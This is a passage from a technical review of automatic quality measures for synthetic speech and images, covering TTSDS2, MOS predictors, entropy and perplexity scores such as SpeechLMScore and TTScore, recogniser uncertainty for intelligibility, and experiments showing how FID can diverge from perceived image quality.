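A synthetic voice can say the right words with a flat melody, or have a lively melody but sound like the wrong speaker. *TTSDS* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2024) therefore calculates separate set distances for several factors and averages the results. The table shows the features in the original score and in its successor, TTSDS2.

| Factor | TTSDS | TTSDS2 |
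|---|---|---|
| General | Middle layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 (both self-supervised) | The same two models plus WavLM |
| Environment | Two estimates of noise and artefacts | Removed |
| Intelligibility | Word error rates from two speech recognisers | Final-layer features of the recognisers |
| Prosody (melody and rhythm) | Pitch, sound lengths and a self-supervised prosody model | Pitch, speaking rate and the prosody model |
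| Speaker | Two speaker-recognition networks | The same |

For each feature, the score is

S = 100 × W_noise / (W_real + W_noise),

where W_real is the Fréchet distance (not squared) from the generated speech to the closest collection of real speech, and W_noise the distance to the closest collection of noise. If these are 2 and 8, the score is 80. A score above 50 means that the feature is closer to real speech than to noise. For vectors, TTSDS uses the same Gaussian formula as FID. For single numbers such as pitch, it matches the sorted values instead, as APEX does.

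In TTSDS, a low word error rate is not good in itself. Speech recognisers make many mistakes on real children's speech, so they should make about as many on a good imitation of it.

Minixhofer and colleagues tested the score on 35 systems in three groups: entries from a 2008 competition, a comparison of systems from 2013 with later neural ones, and recent systems from TTS Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two voices. The score's rank correlations with human judgements ranged from 0.60 to 0.83, while those of two MOS predictors, UTMOS and WVMOS, ranged from 0.05 to 0.85. UTMOS did well on one of the two older groups and WVMOS on the other, possibly because each predictor's training data included similar systems.

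On the nine TTS Arena systems, the rank correlation between the published scores and the votes is 0.72 for TTSDS and 0.05 for UTMOS. The voters heard different recordings from those Minixhofer and colleagues scored, which may have lowered both figures. TTSDS did worse on the middle group, where its correlation was significant only after the researchers left out the speaker factor. They suggest that older systems, which join pieces of real recordings, keep a natural voice even when the result sounds bad. This is plausible, but dropping a factor after seeing the ratings makes the result less convincing.

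### TTSDS2 and newer systems

For *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025), 200 listeners rated 20 voice-cloning systems released between 2022 and 2024. These systems use a short recording of a person to read new text in that person's voice. The tests covered clean audiobooks, noisy audiobooks, YouTube videos and children talking to a virtual tutor. The real recordings had an average MOS of only 3.70, and the best system reached 3.41.

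The researchers chose the features before calculating any correlation with ratings. They split each collection of real speech in half and scored one half against the other, then rejected features whose scores averaged below 95 or varied too much between collections.

The table shows rank correlations with MOS across the 20 systems. X-Vector and RawNet3 are speaker-recognition networks that compare the synthetic voice with a real recording of the same person. SQUIM is a MOS predictor that also receives real speech for comparison. The Fréchet Audio Distance uses CLAP features.

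| Measure | Clean audiobooks | Noisy audiobooks | YouTube | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSDS2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| TTSDS | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| X-Vector | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| RawNet3 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| SQUIM | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| UTMOS | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Fréchet Audio Distance | −0.22 | 0.45 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
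| Word error rate | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.28 | −0.45 |

Listeners also compared each system with real speech and rated its similarity to the speaker. Across all three kinds of rating and four kinds of speech, TTSDS2's correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 and averaged 0.67. No other measure was as consistent, although the two speaker networks had higher correlations on YouTube and children's speech. With 20 systems, a correlation of 0.59 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.82, so the order of the best measures is uncertain.

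CLAP features worked well for music but not in this speech test. The encoder may not be the only problem, because the test used only 60 recordings per system for each kind of speech, which is very few for estimating the covariance of CLAP's 512 features. TTSDS2 combines many features, and its developers consider 50 to 100 recordings enough.

Minixhofer and colleagues also publish TTSDS2 scores for 14 languages, but they collected listener ratings only for English. As a substitute, they compared real speech in different languages and found that a multilingual version of the score tended to be lower for languages that linguists consider less alike (rank correlation −0.51). This shows that the score reflects differences between languages, but not that it matches listeners' ratings in any of them.

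TTSDS2 can also fail to detect when a system reads the wrong words in a natural voice, because it doesn't compare the speech with the text. The researchers therefore report separately how many recordings have a high word error rate.

### Codec quantisation error

In a neural audio codec, an encoder turns the sound into features, and a quantiser replaces them with the nearest entry in a codebook. Each further quantiser encodes the error left by the one before. In *On the Relation Between Speech Quality and Quantized Latent Representations*, Halimeh, Torcoli and colleagues (2025) propose using the size of the final error as a sign of speech quality. If the codebooks fit clean speech best, noisy or distorted speech should leave a larger error.

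One version of their measure is

LQR = σ(x) / σ(e_K),

where σ(x) is the variance of the features and σ(e_K) the variance of the error after the last of K quantisers. If the features have a variance of 100, an error variance of 5 gives a ratio of 20, and an error variance of 25 gives a ratio of 4. Another version averages the ratios for the individual steps. The two gave similar results.

The measure needs neither ratings nor a clean original. The table shows Pearson correlations for the averaged version on two collections of speech cleaned up by enhancement programs. For the dinner-party recordings, listeners rated background noise, speech distortion and overall quality separately. Wav2Vec2-MOS predicts mean opinion scores (MOS).

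| Measure | Film-style dialogue | Dinner parties: background noise | Dinner parties: speech distortion | Dinner parties: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodec error | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Audiodec error | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Funcodec error | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Wav2Vec2-MOS | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

On speech with artificially added noise or distortion, the Encodec and Audiodec measures had correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 with listeners' ratings of overall quality. On real dinner-party recordings, they detected background noise but hardly any distortion of the voice. The systems tested on these recordings also differed less in overall quality and distortion than in noise, which makes high correlations harder to reach.

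The choice of codec had a large effect. Halimeh and colleagues suspect that randomly leaving out quantisers during Funcodec's training weakens the link with quality. The explanation based on clean speech does not fit Encodec's success with film dialogue very well, because Encodec was also trained on noisy speech and music. The researchers tried several versions of each codec and reported only the best, so a developer without ratings to guide the choice of version may get weaker results.

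### MOS predictors on unfamiliar speech

MOS predictors learn directly from ratings, which is an advantage but also makes them depend on the speech in their training data. Cooper and Yamagishi note that even on familiar kinds of speech, all teams in the 2022 VoiceMOS challenge had more trouble with middling and good recordings than with poor ones.

*SCOREQ* (Ragano, Skoglund and Hines, 2024) tested predictors on speech like their training data and on other kinds of speech. The table shows Pearson correlations with MOS on two test sets for each. NISQA and NORESQA-MOS are existing predictors. The "ordinary" predictor is wav2vec 2.0 tuned to reduce the squared error of its predicted MOS.

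| Measure | Ratings used in training | Telephone speech | Synthetic speech (VoiceMOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | Telephone | 0.91, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.64 |
| NORESQA-MOS | VoiceMOS | 0.68, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.91 |
| Ordinary predictor | Telephone | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.75, 0.69 |
| Ordinary predictor | VoiceMOS | 0.82, 0.86 | 0.90, 0.98 |
| SCOREQ | Telephone | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.86, 0.82 |
| SCOREQ | VoiceMOS | 0.87, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.97 |
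| NOMAD | None | 0.73, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.42 |

Every predictor did worse on the unfamiliar kind of speech. Ragano and colleagues found that ordinary training leads a predictor to group recordings by type of damage instead of ordering them by quality. SCOREQ's training compares recordings three at a time. If their ratings are 4.5, 2.0 and 1.5, it moves the features of the 2.0 recording closer to those of the 1.5 recording than the 4.5 recording. This reduced the drop in performance on unfamiliar speech but did not remove it.

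NOMAD is a distance trained without listener ratings. It fine-tunes wav2vec 2.0 to follow an older similarity formula, then measures how far a recording's features are from those of unrelated clean speech. On synthetic speech, it did better than the telephone-trained NISQA in one test and worse in the other, and it did not beat the ordinary predictor in either. Training without ratings is therefore not enough to make a measure reliable on new material.

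Suitable reference recordings may matter more than whether a measure was trained on ratings. On the YouTube and children's speech in the TTSDS2 study, the speaker networks, TTSDS2 and SQUIM all compared the synthetic speech with suitable real speech, and all did far better than UTMOS. SQUIM did so even though it was trained on ratings. UTMOS uses only the synthetic recording and may give a low score to a faithful copy of a noisy room or a child's voice. The speaker networks probably also benefited because every system had to imitate a particular person, and a poor imitation often sounds poor in other ways. They might be much less useful for a generator with a single fixed voice.

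Predictors also match listeners' ratings better on some questions than on others. In Göring and colleagues' test, the best score from Audiobox Aesthetics, a predictor for speech, music and other sounds, had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with ratings of audio quality but only 0.47 with ratings of naturalness. NISQA and several other predictors did worse.

Even a little fitting to ratings can make a measure less reliable on new speech. Minixhofer and colleagues replaced TTSDS2's simple average of four factors with weights fitted to the MOS of three kinds of speech, then tested the fitted version on the fourth, holding out each kind in turn. It did worse than the simple average on clean audiobooks (0.65 against 0.75), noisy audiobooks (0.51 against 0.59) and YouTube videos (0.66 against 0.75), but much better on children's speech (0.85 against 0.61).

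## Listening tests of entropy measures for speech

An entropy measure needs neither the listener ratings that MOS predictors train on nor the suitable real speech that most distances use for comparison. This would be most useful where ratings are scarce, such as in less-studied languages, so good results in English are not enough.

### Uncertainty in wav2vec

Ravuri and colleagues got their best results from wav2vec, the 2019 predecessor of wav2vec 2.0. It is trained to pick the piece of sound that comes next from a set that also contains wrong pieces. For each short time window, the model gives every candidate a raw score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The quality measure for a recording is the entropy of these probabilities, averaged over all windows.

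If a window has four candidates with raw scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, their probabilities are 0.71 for the first and 0.10 for each of the others, and the entropy is 0.92 nats. Raw scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.48 for the first and 0.17 for each of the others, and an entropy of 1.27 nats. A recording with just these two windows would score 1.09, the mean of their entropies.

Ravuri and colleagues also tried two substitutes that take less computation, the largest raw score in each window and the standard deviation of the scores. Both should be high when the model is confident. The table shows rank correlations with listeners' ratings of naturalness for the English recordings of the 2022 VoiceMOS challenge. The recognisers are versions of wav2vec 2.0 with an extra layer that gives a probability for each letter.

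| Model | Entropy | Largest score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | −0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| vq-wav2vec, a version with discrete units | −0.69 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Six wav2vec 2.0 recognisers | −0.44 to −0.23 | −0.02 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.52 |

Ravuri and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.92 for SSL-MOS, the challenge's trained baseline, but that figure is across systems, while their own correlations are across single recordings. For single recordings, Huang and colleagues report 0.87 for SSL-MOS on the challenge's test set. Training on thousands of rated recordings therefore improved the correlation by about 0.17, and wav2vec did well for a model trained without ratings.

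### Why the older model did better

Wav2vec 2.0 is generally the stronger speech model, but Ravuri and colleagues offer two explanations for its weaker results. The first is that wav2vec's probabilities concern the sound itself, while a recogniser's concern letters, which are less directly related to audio quality. The second is that wav2vec 2.0 is too capable. If it identifies the letters in slightly damaged speech as confidently as in perfect speech, its entropy cannot distinguish the two.

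They tested the second explanation by weakening their best recogniser with dropout, which sets a random share of the features to zero. They applied dropout to 100 copies of each recording's features, ran the main part of the network on every copy and averaged the raw scores. Moderate dropout raised the correlation with ratings by up to about 0.10.

This supports the second explanation but leaves much of the gap unexplained. The recogniser's best result without dropout was 0.52, so a gain of 0.10 would bring it to about 0.62 at most, still below wav2vec. Using a weaker recogniser is not enough to raise the correlation either. The recogniser trained on only ten minutes of transcribed speech had the lowest entropy correlation of the six, at −0.23.

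Another of their results fits the first explanation. The recogniser's uncertainty scores had an average correlation of about 0.70 with its word error rate. The word error rate had a correlation of −0.53 with the ratings, compared with only −0.37 for the recogniser's entropy. So its uncertainty mainly reflected how recognisable the words were, which is only part of what makes speech sound natural. However, no experiment isolates the effect of the training task, because the two generations of wav2vec also differ in design.

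### French, Chinese and singing

The correlations were much lower outside spoken English. Ravuri and colleagues used recordings from the 2022 challenge and its successor, which *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023* (Cooper, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes. One of the two Chinese sets contains natural speech with added noise, some of it cleaned up by enhancement programs. The singing set contains English songs that a program has converted to another singer's voice. The last column gives the results after wav2vec was trained further on the target audio.

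| Recordings | wav2vec | vq-wav2vec | wav2vec after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| French synthesis, first test | 0.26 | 0.21 | Above 0.70 |
| French synthesis, second test | 0.17 | 0.21 | Above 0.70 |
| Chinese synthesis | 0.19 | 0.26 | Above 0.70 |
| Chinese noisy and enhanced speech | 0.34 | 0.41 | Above 0.70 |
| English singing | 0.19 | 0.28 | About 0.50 |

Both versions of wav2vec were trained on English speech. Unfamiliar sounds probably raise their uncertainty about both good and bad recordings, which hides the effect of quality. Wav2vec 2.0 performed even worse, including in its multilingual and French versions, and dropout helped only slightly.

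MOS predictors trained on English also had trouble with French. SSL-MOS and UTMOS had rank correlations above 0.5 across systems in one French test but below 0.35 in the other, although the two tasks were similar. Cooper and colleagues suspect that echo in one set of training recordings contributed. Singing was easier for trained predictors. The teams that entered the singing test had an average correlation of 0.67 across systems, and the best reached 0.87, although no team reported training on songs. Erratic listener ratings are therefore unlikely to explain wav2vec's poor results on singing.

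Ravuri and colleagues trained wav2vec further on good recordings of the target kind, using its usual training method and no ratings. They argue that developers can often get natural or nearly natural recordings similar to the ones they want to score. The correlations rose sharply, but the good recordings appear to have come from the evaluation data. A model tends to be more confident about recordings it has trained on, so if those are mostly the good ones, its confidence will correlate with quality even if it has learned nothing general about quality.

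Another result avoids most of this problem. When Ravuri and colleagues trained on all the noisy and enhanced Chinese recordings, good and bad, the correlation was about 0.60, lower than with good recordings only but well above the original 0.34. Some of the benefit therefore seems to be real.

A small listening test may be a better option where possible. For the Chinese synthesis set, Huang and colleagues gave teams only 136 rated recordings in addition to the English ones. SSL-MOS then reached 0.85 on single recordings it had not trained on.

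### SpeechLMScore

The entropy in wav2vec depends on the model's whole prediction, whatever sound follows. SpeechLMScore, from Maiti, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *SpeechLMScore*, instead uses the probability of the sounds that actually occur:

1. Calculate HuBERT features for every 20 milliseconds of the recording, using the network's third layer.
2. Replace each set of features with the nearest of 50 typical patterns, so that the recording becomes a sequence of tokens.
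3. Merge repeated tokens, so that 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 2 becomes 5, 9, 2.
4. Use a language model trained on thousands of hours of audiobooks to calculate the probability of each token after the earlier ones.
5. Average the logarithms of these probabilities.

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the score is −1.39. The score is the cross-entropy with its sign reversed, so higher is better.

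Merging repeated tokens partly prevents a steady hum from scoring well, because a perfectly steady sound would shrink to very few tokens. But merging also removes information about how long each sound lasts. Maiti and colleagues trained another language model on the unmerged tokens, and its correlation with ratings on the challenge's test set was 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the same model with merging. Leaving the tokens unmerged therefore slightly improved agreement with listeners, but it may also make it easier for a hum to score well.

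The table shows rank correlations for the standard version on all the English recordings of the 2022 challenge, and for each of their three sources. Voice conversion makes a recording of one person sound like another person.

| Source | Systems | Single recordings | Across systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice conversion | 79 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Newer text-to-speech | 10 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Older text-to-speech | 98 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
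| All | 187 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Maiti and colleagues found that the score responds more to fluency than to pitch, and they regard pitch as the main factor in judgements of older synthesisers. The correlation of 0.44 across newer text-to-speech systems is very uncertain because it is based on only ten systems.

On the same recordings, wav2vec's entropy correlated at 0.70 with individual ratings, clearly better than 0.47. One likely reason is that 50 patterns can't represent much acoustic detail. Two recordings of a vowel, one clean and one slightly buzzing, may well become the same token, so the language model can't distinguish them.

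Averaging over a whole recording can also hide a short fault. Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation*, studied this in models that continue a spoken opening. The models received pairs of recordings with the same opening. One continued normally, and the other suddenly changed in speaker, emotion, background or room. In the stronger models, the tokens became sharply less probable at the change, and their probability returned to normal shortly afterwards.

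A model passes a pair if it gives the normal recording a lower perplexity. Hsu and colleagues compared the models' pass rates with listeners' ratings of speech the same models generated. The rank correlation was 0.65 when they calculated perplexity over the whole recording and 0.70 when they used only the half-second after the change. It was 0.74 when they used the full continuation but corrected for how probable it would have been without the opening.

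The advantage of a short window is less clear for individual attributes. Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, averaged 0.44 for the whole recording and 0.40 for the half-second after the change. It averaged 0.50 for the most improbable half-second of the recording, which a developer can find without knowing where a fault lies. The rankings included only seven models, so these differences could be due to chance. The experiment also tests how well perplexity ranks speech models, not how well it scores a single generated recording.

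### TTScore

A synthesiser can read "the cat sat" when the text says "the rat sat". SpeechLMScore has no access to the text, so it cannot detect the mistake. *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* introduces TTScore, which calculates the probability of the speech tokens given the text they should express:

TTScore-int = (1/T) Σ ln p(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, x),

where x is the text as a sequence of speech sounds, cᵢ is the i-th token in the recording and T is the number of tokens. The model learned the relation between text and tokens from 960 hours of read English. If the text calls for an "r" and the tokens look like a "k", their probability should be low, even if "cat" is the commoner word.

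The researchers tested the score on ratings from VoiceMOS and from SOMOS, which contains speech from 200 newer neural synthesisers. They also trained language models on tokens from different HuBERT layers, without the text. Later layers retain more of the speech's content and less of its sound than early layers do. Every model in the table has 500 token types except SpeechLMScore, which has 50. The values are rank correlations with MOS, with signs set so that higher is better.

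| Score | SOMOS: single recordings | SOMOS: systems | VoiceMOS: single recordings | VoiceMOS: systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechLMScore | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Without text, layer 3 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Without text, layer 9 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| TTScore-int, layer 9 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Word error rate | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Character error rate | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

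SpeechLMScore was almost useless on the newer synthesisers in SOMOS, where its correlation across systems was 0.08. Better tokens raised the correlation to 0.62, and adding the text raised it to 0.71, though the 95% intervals for these two values overlap. Unlike on SOMOS, layer 3 tokens did better than layer 9 tokens on the older VoiceMOS systems, and adding the text slightly hurt. Many of those systems are noisy or robotic, and tokens that mainly represent the words do not capture all of that damage.

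TTScore-int also did better than character error rate on single SOMOS recordings, but not clearly better across systems. The correlation of 0.42 is better than it looks because SOMOS ratings are inconsistent. Cumlin found that two random halves of the ratings correlate at only 0.28. At that level of agreement, even a perfect measure would be expected to correlate at only about 0.66 with the full average. The ratings in the subset used for this test may be somewhat more consistent.

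TTScore-int mainly measures intelligibility. Across VoiceMOS systems, its Pearson correlation with word error rate was 0.95, compared with 0.55 for the layer 9 model without text. The word error rates came from a speech recogniser, so the correlation does not directly show that people understood the words.

A companion score, TTScore-pro, applies the same formula to tokens that represent pitch. Its values tended to fall when the researchers reversed or inverted the melody of real speech. But its rank correlation with MOS across systems was only 0.46 on VoiceMOS and 0.18 on SOMOS. Listeners in these datasets rated overall quality or naturalness, so these correlations don't show how well the score would match ratings of melody alone.

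### Recogniser uncertainty and the words people hear

Researchers can test intelligibility more directly than opinion scores do, by counting the words listeners repeat or write down correctly. Two studies compare these counts with the uncertainty of speech recognisers. Both use recordings of real people with added noise, not synthetic voices.

Karbasi, Bleeck and Kolossa (2020), in *Non-intrusive speech intelligibility prediction using automatic speech recognition derived measures*, predicted whether a listener would recognise each keyword in short, nonsensical commands. Their speech recogniser gives each possible word a probability based on how well it fits the sound. In a pilot experiment with 20 people with normal hearing, predictions from the entropy of these probabilities were right for 78.4% of the words. Predictions from another measure, called dispersion, were right for 84.1%, so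 they used dispersion for the rest of the study.

Dispersion is the average log ratio between the probabilities of every pair among the five most probable words, with the larger probability divided by the smaller. For example, three words with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have log ratios of 1.25, 1.95 and 0.69, so their dispersion is 1.30. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 give a dispersion of only 0.31. High dispersion means that the recogniser gives some words much higher probabilities than others. Karbasi and colleagues suggest that entropy did worse because it includes all the unlikely words, which add little useful information.

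The same team tested nine hearing-aid users aged 62 to 79, who listened without their aids. The researchers imitated each person's hearing loss by removing sounds below that person's hearing thresholds before giving the recording to the recogniser. The table shows the average share of words for which each measure correctly predicted success or failure. STOI is a standard formula that compares noisy speech with the clean original.

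| Measure | Correct predictions for hearing-aid users |
|---|---|
| STOI | 74.7% |
| Dispersion | 74.3% |
| Estimated loudness of speech relative to noise | 70.2% |
| Dispersion and estimated loudness together | 75.0% |

Dispersion did about as well as STOI without needing a clean original. However, these percentages are less impressive than they seem, because if a person recognised 70% of the words, a program that always predicted success would be right 70% of the time. The comparison also favours dispersion in one respect, since the researchers adjusted it, but not STOI, for each person's hearing loss. The method also used listener data, because a small extra network learned from listeners' answers how to turn each measure into a prediction.

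Entropy did better in the later study. In *Unsupervised Uncertainty Measures of Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-intrusive Speech Intelligibility Prediction*, Tu, Ma and Barker (2022) combined six modern recognisers and estimated the entropy from their ten most probable transcripts of each sentence. They tested several sets of recognisers, each with different additional training, on the noisy commands. The table shows the correlation between low entropy and the share of words that listeners got right, after fitting a curve to relate the two scales.

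| Additional training | Recogniser's word error rate | Correlation with listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 49% | 0.79 |
| Clean commands | 33% | 0.44 |
| Commands with other kinds of noise | 21% | 0.92 |
| Commands with the same noise as the test | 17% | 0.94 |

Training on clean commands made the recognisers more accurate but made their uncertainty much less informative. They probably learned to assign high confidence to the limited vocabulary without learning how noise obscures it. Ravuri and colleagues' second explanation involves a similar problem, in which a recogniser's confidence no longer reflects what a listener can hear. Here, training with noise solved the problem, and the exact kind of noise made little difference.

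Tu and colleagues also used data from a competition on hearing aids, in which 27 people with hearing loss listened to sentences processed by ten systems. When the test included listeners or systems absent from the training data, entropy had a correlation of 0.73 with the share of words the listeners got right. The competition's baseline, a relative of STOI, reached 0.53. Counting the words that the recognisers got right gave 0.72, so entropy's main advantage is that it doesn't require the correct text. Simulating each listener's hearing loss helped little, raising the correlation from 0.75 to 0.77 in a separate test whose listeners and systems also appeared in the training data.

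The results are good evidence that recogniser uncertainty can predict how noise affects comprehension. But synthetic speech can also fail by pronouncing the wrong sounds clearly.

### Fluent gibberish

A speech generator with too little information about the words may produce a clear, natural voice that speaks no real language. *Are These Even Words?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in LipDiffuser, which creates speech from silent video of a person's face. If the lips are hidden or the picture is poor, the program may confuse sounds or invent them. Wang and Szekely note in *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* that text-to-speech systems based on such models are also sometimes unintelligible or add sounds that are not speech.

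De Oliveira and colleagues generated pure gibberish with an early version of LipDiffuser that received a description of the speaker's voice but no information about the words. DistillMOS, a MOS predictor, consistently gave the gibberish good scores. Neither DistillMOS nor UTMOSv2 could separate it from the original recordings of talks. SpeechLMScore couldn't either, although it is based on a language model.

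The researchers then tested several other models for calculating perplexity. TWIST is a speech model that starts from a text language model, and SpeechGPT handles both speech and text. Two other methods transcribe the speech and calculate the perplexity of the transcript with the text model GPT-2. One uses the older recogniser QuartzNet, and the other uses the more robust Parakeet.

The first two columns below show rank correlations with phoneme error rate, the share of speech sounds that a recogniser identifies differently in the test recording and the original. The last column shows the correlation with the word error rate of ten people who transcribed 125 recordings from several lip-to-speech systems, with two transcripts per recording. In all columns, higher values mean better agreement.

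| Score | Noisy speech: phoneme errors | Lip-to-speech: phoneme errors | Lip-to-speech: people's word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechLMScore, HuBERT layer 3 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| SpeechLMScore, HuBERT layer 6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| TWIST | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SpeechGPT | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| QuartzNet and GPT-2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Parakeet and GPT-2 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
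| DistillMOS | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

DistillMOS correlated strongly with intelligibility on noisy speech but had essentially no correlation with how accurately people transcribed lip-to-speech output. Noise reduces both sound quality and intelligibility, so a measure of one also predicts the other. LipDiffuser's output can sound clean even when the words are unintelligible, so sound quality no longer predicts intelligibility. A high correlation on noisy recordings is therefore no evidence that a measure detects lost words in generated speech.

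The transcript method worked better with QuartzNet, the weaker recogniser, than with Parakeet. Parakeet is good at turning unclear sounds into sensible words, so GPT-2 often receives a plausible sentence that the recording did not contain. QuartzNet's mistakes leave more evidence of the problem in the transcript. With 125 recordings, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.52 to 0.73 for QuartzNet's correlation of 0.64 and 0.39 to 0.65 for TWIST's 0.53, so it is uncertain which correlation is higher.

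SpeechLMScore improved with tokens from a later HuBERT layer, as the models without text did on SOMOS, but it still could not clearly separate gibberish from meaningful speech. TWIST and the transcript methods separated the two best, which suggests that detecting gibberish requires information about which words go together. The models that work directly on speech may learn too little of this from audio alone.

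### Naturalness, intelligibility and plausible wording

The measures in this family match different human judgements, and the table gives the best match for each measure. "Plausible wording" means that the words form a likely sentence. No listener rated plausibility in these studies, so the entry for it relies on the tests with gibberish.

| Measure | Closest human judgement | Likely blind spot |
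|---|---|---|
| wav2vec entropy | Naturalness of spoken English | Quality in unfamiliar languages and singing |
| SpeechLMScore | Naturalness, mainly of converted voices | Pitch, newer synthesisers and gibberish |
| TTScore-int | Intelligibility of the intended words | Noise and unnatural melody |
| Recogniser entropy or dispersion | Intelligibility of real speech in noise | Wrong words spoken clearly |
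| Perplexity from TWIST or a transcript | Plausible wording | A sensible sentence that differs from the text |

De Oliveira and colleagues did not test wav2vec's entropy on gibberish. The model predicts only a fraction of a second ahead, so its entropy might be quite low for a smooth sequence of familiar speech sounds, even if the words mean nothing.

Plausible wording can also be wrong. If a synthesiser is given the text "the bank closes at five" but clearly says "the bank closes at nine", the voice is natural, every word is intelligible and the sentence is likely. Of the measures in the table, only TTScore-int uses the text and could detect the error. Conversely, a correct reading of an unusual surname or a list of random numbers may have a high perplexity, although listeners would easily understand it.

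## Experiments that separate the score from perceived quality

DistillMOS tracked intelligibility well on noisy recordings but not on lip-to-speech output. This can happen whenever a measure responds to something that usually, but not always, changes along with the quality it is meant to track. Better image generators, for example, tend to produce sharper pictures, more convincing objects and a more realistic mix of scenes, so a measure that responded only to the mix of scenes could still rank the generators correctly.

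An experimenter can find out what a measure responds to by changing one thing at a time. If people can't see or hear the change, the score should hardly move. If the change makes the output worse in known steps, the score should get worse at every step.

### Matching ImageNet classes

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, tested whether FID can improve when the images do not. There was reason to suspect it could, because the features FID uses are only one step away from Inception-v3's scores for the ImageNet classes and so correspond closely to those classes. The network has no class for people and labels portraits "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard", depending on what surrounds the face.

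In the first experiment, the researchers counted how often the network ranked each class first across 50,000 real images, then selected generated images to match those counts. Suppose the network labels 20% of real portraits "seat belt" but only 10% of generated ones. From 2,000 generated portraits, the researchers would keep all 200 with that label and 800 of the other 1,800. The 1,000 selected portraits would then have the same share of "seat belt" labels as the real ones, without any change to the images themselves. This kind of selection lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five collections of images.

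In the second experiment, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 images, gave each one a weight, adjusted the weights to make FID as low as possible, and drew 50,000 of the images using the weights as probabilities. They then recalculated the Fréchet distance with three other encoders, since a real improvement should lower those distances too. Of these, ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier, while SwAV and CLIP did not learn from ImageNet's labels.

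| Images | FID before and after | Change in FID | Change with ResNet-50 | Change with SwAV | Change with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30, 1.78 | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25, 3.05 | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65, 2.11 | −63% | −33% | −10% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96, 3.59 | −72% | −38% | −17% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25, 5.92 | −42% | −17% | −6% | −5% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues could not see an improvement in the pictures when FID fell by two thirds, a drop that would normally count as a breakthrough and that anyone should be able to see. Faces with the largest weights had obvious flaws about as often as those with the smallest. The researchers judged this by eye and did not run a viewing test, so a slight improvement remains possible.

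Because the weights were chosen to minimise FID directly, the improvement might have come from exploiting the Gaussian formula rather than the ImageNet classes. Two further results suggest that it came from the classes. KID, which uses a different formula on the same features, improved just as misleadingly. And when the researchers matched only which classes ranked near the top for each image, FID still fell nearly as far. Matching classes from the middle of the ranking had much less effect.

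Nobody selects images this way in ordinary work, but training can have a similar effect by accident. Projected FastGAN's second network relies on features from an ImageNet classifier. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 at roughly equal FID and found that its faces were more distorted. The CLIP distance correctly favoured StyleGAN2, and an earlier preference study had also found Projected FastGAN's faces worse. The two projected GANs among Stein and colleagues' bedroom generators use the same technique, so leaked class information may well partly explain why they did so much better on FID than with viewers.

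### Resizing and compression

Inception-v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so FID software has to resize pictures of any other size first. To shrink a picture properly, a program must average over all the pixels that each new pixel replaces. For example, if a picture has alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, halving its width by averaging gives an even grey, but keeping every second column gives solid black.

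Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the usual FID programs, written with the TensorFlow and PyTorch libraries, averaged over too few pixels when shrinking images, which made hair and glasses jagged. The image library PIL averaged over enough pixels. The table shows FID for large portraits that Parmar and colleagues shrank in different ways. In the first two columns of results, they always shrank the reference photographs with PIL's bicubic method.

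| Resizing method | The same real photographs | Generated portraits | Generated portraits, with the reference also resized this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
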